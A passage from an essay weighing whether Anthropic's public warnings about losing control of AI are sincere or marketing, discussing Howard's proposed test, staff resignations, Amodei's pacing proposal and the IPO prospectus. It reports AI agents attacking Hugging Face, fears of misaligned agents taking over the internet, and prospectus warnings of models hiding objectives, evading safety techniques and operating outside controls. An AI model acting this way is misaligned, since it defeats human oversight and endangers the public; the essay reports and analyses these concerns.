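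As a remedy, Newport wants AI companies to talk like other consumer businesses. They would explain the benefits, justify the price, take full responsibility for any harm, and say they don't intend to cause existential damage. But nobody at Anthropic claims to intend a loss of control, so a statement about intentions would reassure people without making them safer. A commenter on Newport's website pointed out that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and worked hard to hide it. If AI companies are creating a serious risk, it is better for them to talk about it, even for selfish reasons.

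### Howard's proposed test

In a thread quoted by Willison (2026) on 10 June, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, suggested a way for a company to show that it means what it says. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard said this would stop the frontier from advancing "by definition" and would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its best model for frontier research and saying that it would sabotage others who tried to do the same.

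Howard would rather open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it down. He argues only that if a company has the best model and says AI should slow down, it should keep its own researchers from using that model.

The proposal wouldn't work as he describes. If the second-best lab can use the best model, it may build a better one. The rule would then apply to the new leader, a third lab could overtake that one, and progress might continue almost as fast as before. The leader could also keep improving its models with human researchers and its older models. The rule would stop any one company from using its lead to extend that lead, which would help with the imbalance of power but not necessarily slow progress. A lab could also avoid the rule by keeping its best model secret so that it isn't ranked.

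Howard's rule has another problem as a test of sincerity. It would give the best available tool to the rivals whose progress worries Favaro and Clark, so a company that sincerely shared their worry would refuse to follow it, as would a company that only wanted to stay ahead.

A narrower version would be more revealing. Anthropic could keep its best internal model away from work that makes its models more capable, let its safety researchers use it, and have outside evaluators confirm this. Rivals would gain only time, and Anthropic would lose some of its lead, so choosing to do this would be good evidence that it believes its own warning.

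### Evidence that Anthropic means it

Some outside observers think the concern is sincere. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found in the June paper "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". This is one person's impression, but it usefully recognizes that marketing and sincerity can coexist. Karpf's view that the concern is genuine is stronger evidence, because he is a harsh critic who would have an easier case if Amodei were lying.

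Amodei's record supports the same conclusion. He points to work on AI's risks that he helped with in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed and ten before the IPO. He can't have formed the belief to sell these shares, though he can still choose when and how forcefully to express it.

#### Resignations and the July statement

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that improves itself (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Within a day his posts had reached more than 100 million people. That week Joe Benton, another former member of an Anthropic safety team, wrote that humanity "may not survive this transition" (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026).

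Coxon and Benton were not marketing Anthropic when they left and publicly accused it of recklessness. Their accounts are good evidence that its researchers fear losing control of AI, but poor evidence that the company acts on this fear, since both complained that it puts the race with competitors first. The State of AI reports that Coxon called the safety work at Anthropic sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead.

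People at other AI companies share the fear. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Rivals would have little reason to endorse an idea that only advertised Anthropic. However, they might all benefit from making AI sound powerful, and signing required little of them.

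#### Amodei's September proposal

Amodei's (2026) call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was published on 12 September and goes further than the June paper. Amodei gives two reasons for the change. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also writes that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

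He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company lets outside evaluators work inside it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how an AI agent might deceive or cheat. He says researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

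The proposal is moderately good evidence that Anthropic was sincere. Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own, and it has since let evaluators in. But the steps that would slow its models depend on other companies and governments. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes the plan attractive but also means Anthropic gives up little by supporting it. He says "pacing does not mean halting model training", and Anthropic went public two months later as planned.

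Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Figures for that lost revenue would be stronger evidence than any essay, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would try to do so cheaply.

#### The prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in late September that Anthropic's prospectus warned of risks to humanity, according to *Advanced AI could pose 'catastrophic or existential risks to humanity', Anthropic warns* (Milmo, 2026). The document became public on 26 October.

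*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its acknowledgment that people "within our organization" share this concern. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. It warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the cost of a catastrophic accident.

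The company warned that a misaligned model used for its coding or research, including safety research, could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models", or that models could end up "operating outside of our intended controls". This passage is more specific about how misalignment could spread than anything in the June paper, but the company gave no data showing that this has happened.

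The State of AI argues that the prospectus deserves more weight than earlier warnings because Anthropic is legally liable for what it says there. For the previous five years, discussing existential risk had little downside for the company because it helped its brand. But shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, while they have much less to complain about if it lists a risk that never materializes. Once Amodei had publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to include the warning even if nobody else at the company believed it.

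The length of the warnings is also weak evidence. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But the section from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that isn't generally seen as a danger to humanity, ran to 50,400. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary problems such as losing key staff, running short of computing power or depending on a few large customers.

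The prospectus is evidence against the simplest form of the marketing charge, that Anthropic frightens the public while privately telling investors there is nothing to worry about. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's leaders are as worried as they say, because a careful company would have written something similar whether or not its leaders were worried.

### What a motive can and can't prove

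Even if Anthropic published the June paper only to raise its share price, Claude might still be speeding up AI development, and people might still lose control of it. Whether those claims are true depends on what the models do, not on Anthropic's motives. Critics such as Sacks have motives too. He is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI startups may do better under light regulation, but he could still be right about regulatory capture.

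A motive does affect how far to take someone's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. If a company is three times as likely to issue a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, the warning should raise the reader's estimate to 25%. If the company would profit from the warning and would issue it in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%, because the warning is then not evidence for or against the danger.

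The same skepticism applies to the choice of evidence. A company with shares to sell can publish its most impressive figures and omit the dull ones without stating anything false. So the marketing charge gives readers a good reason to want someone outside Anthropic to look at the records, but not to ignore what that person finds.

Karpf doubts that outsiders invited by the company can do this job. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much, he thinks the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited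 Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

His argument applies even if Anthropic is sincere, because its leaders or their priorities could change after the evaluators move in. Newport reaches a similar conclusion, though he views the danger very differently. He wants the US government to make its voluntary program of pre-release model assessments mandatory, and to call the bluff of any company that boasts about how destructive its products could be.
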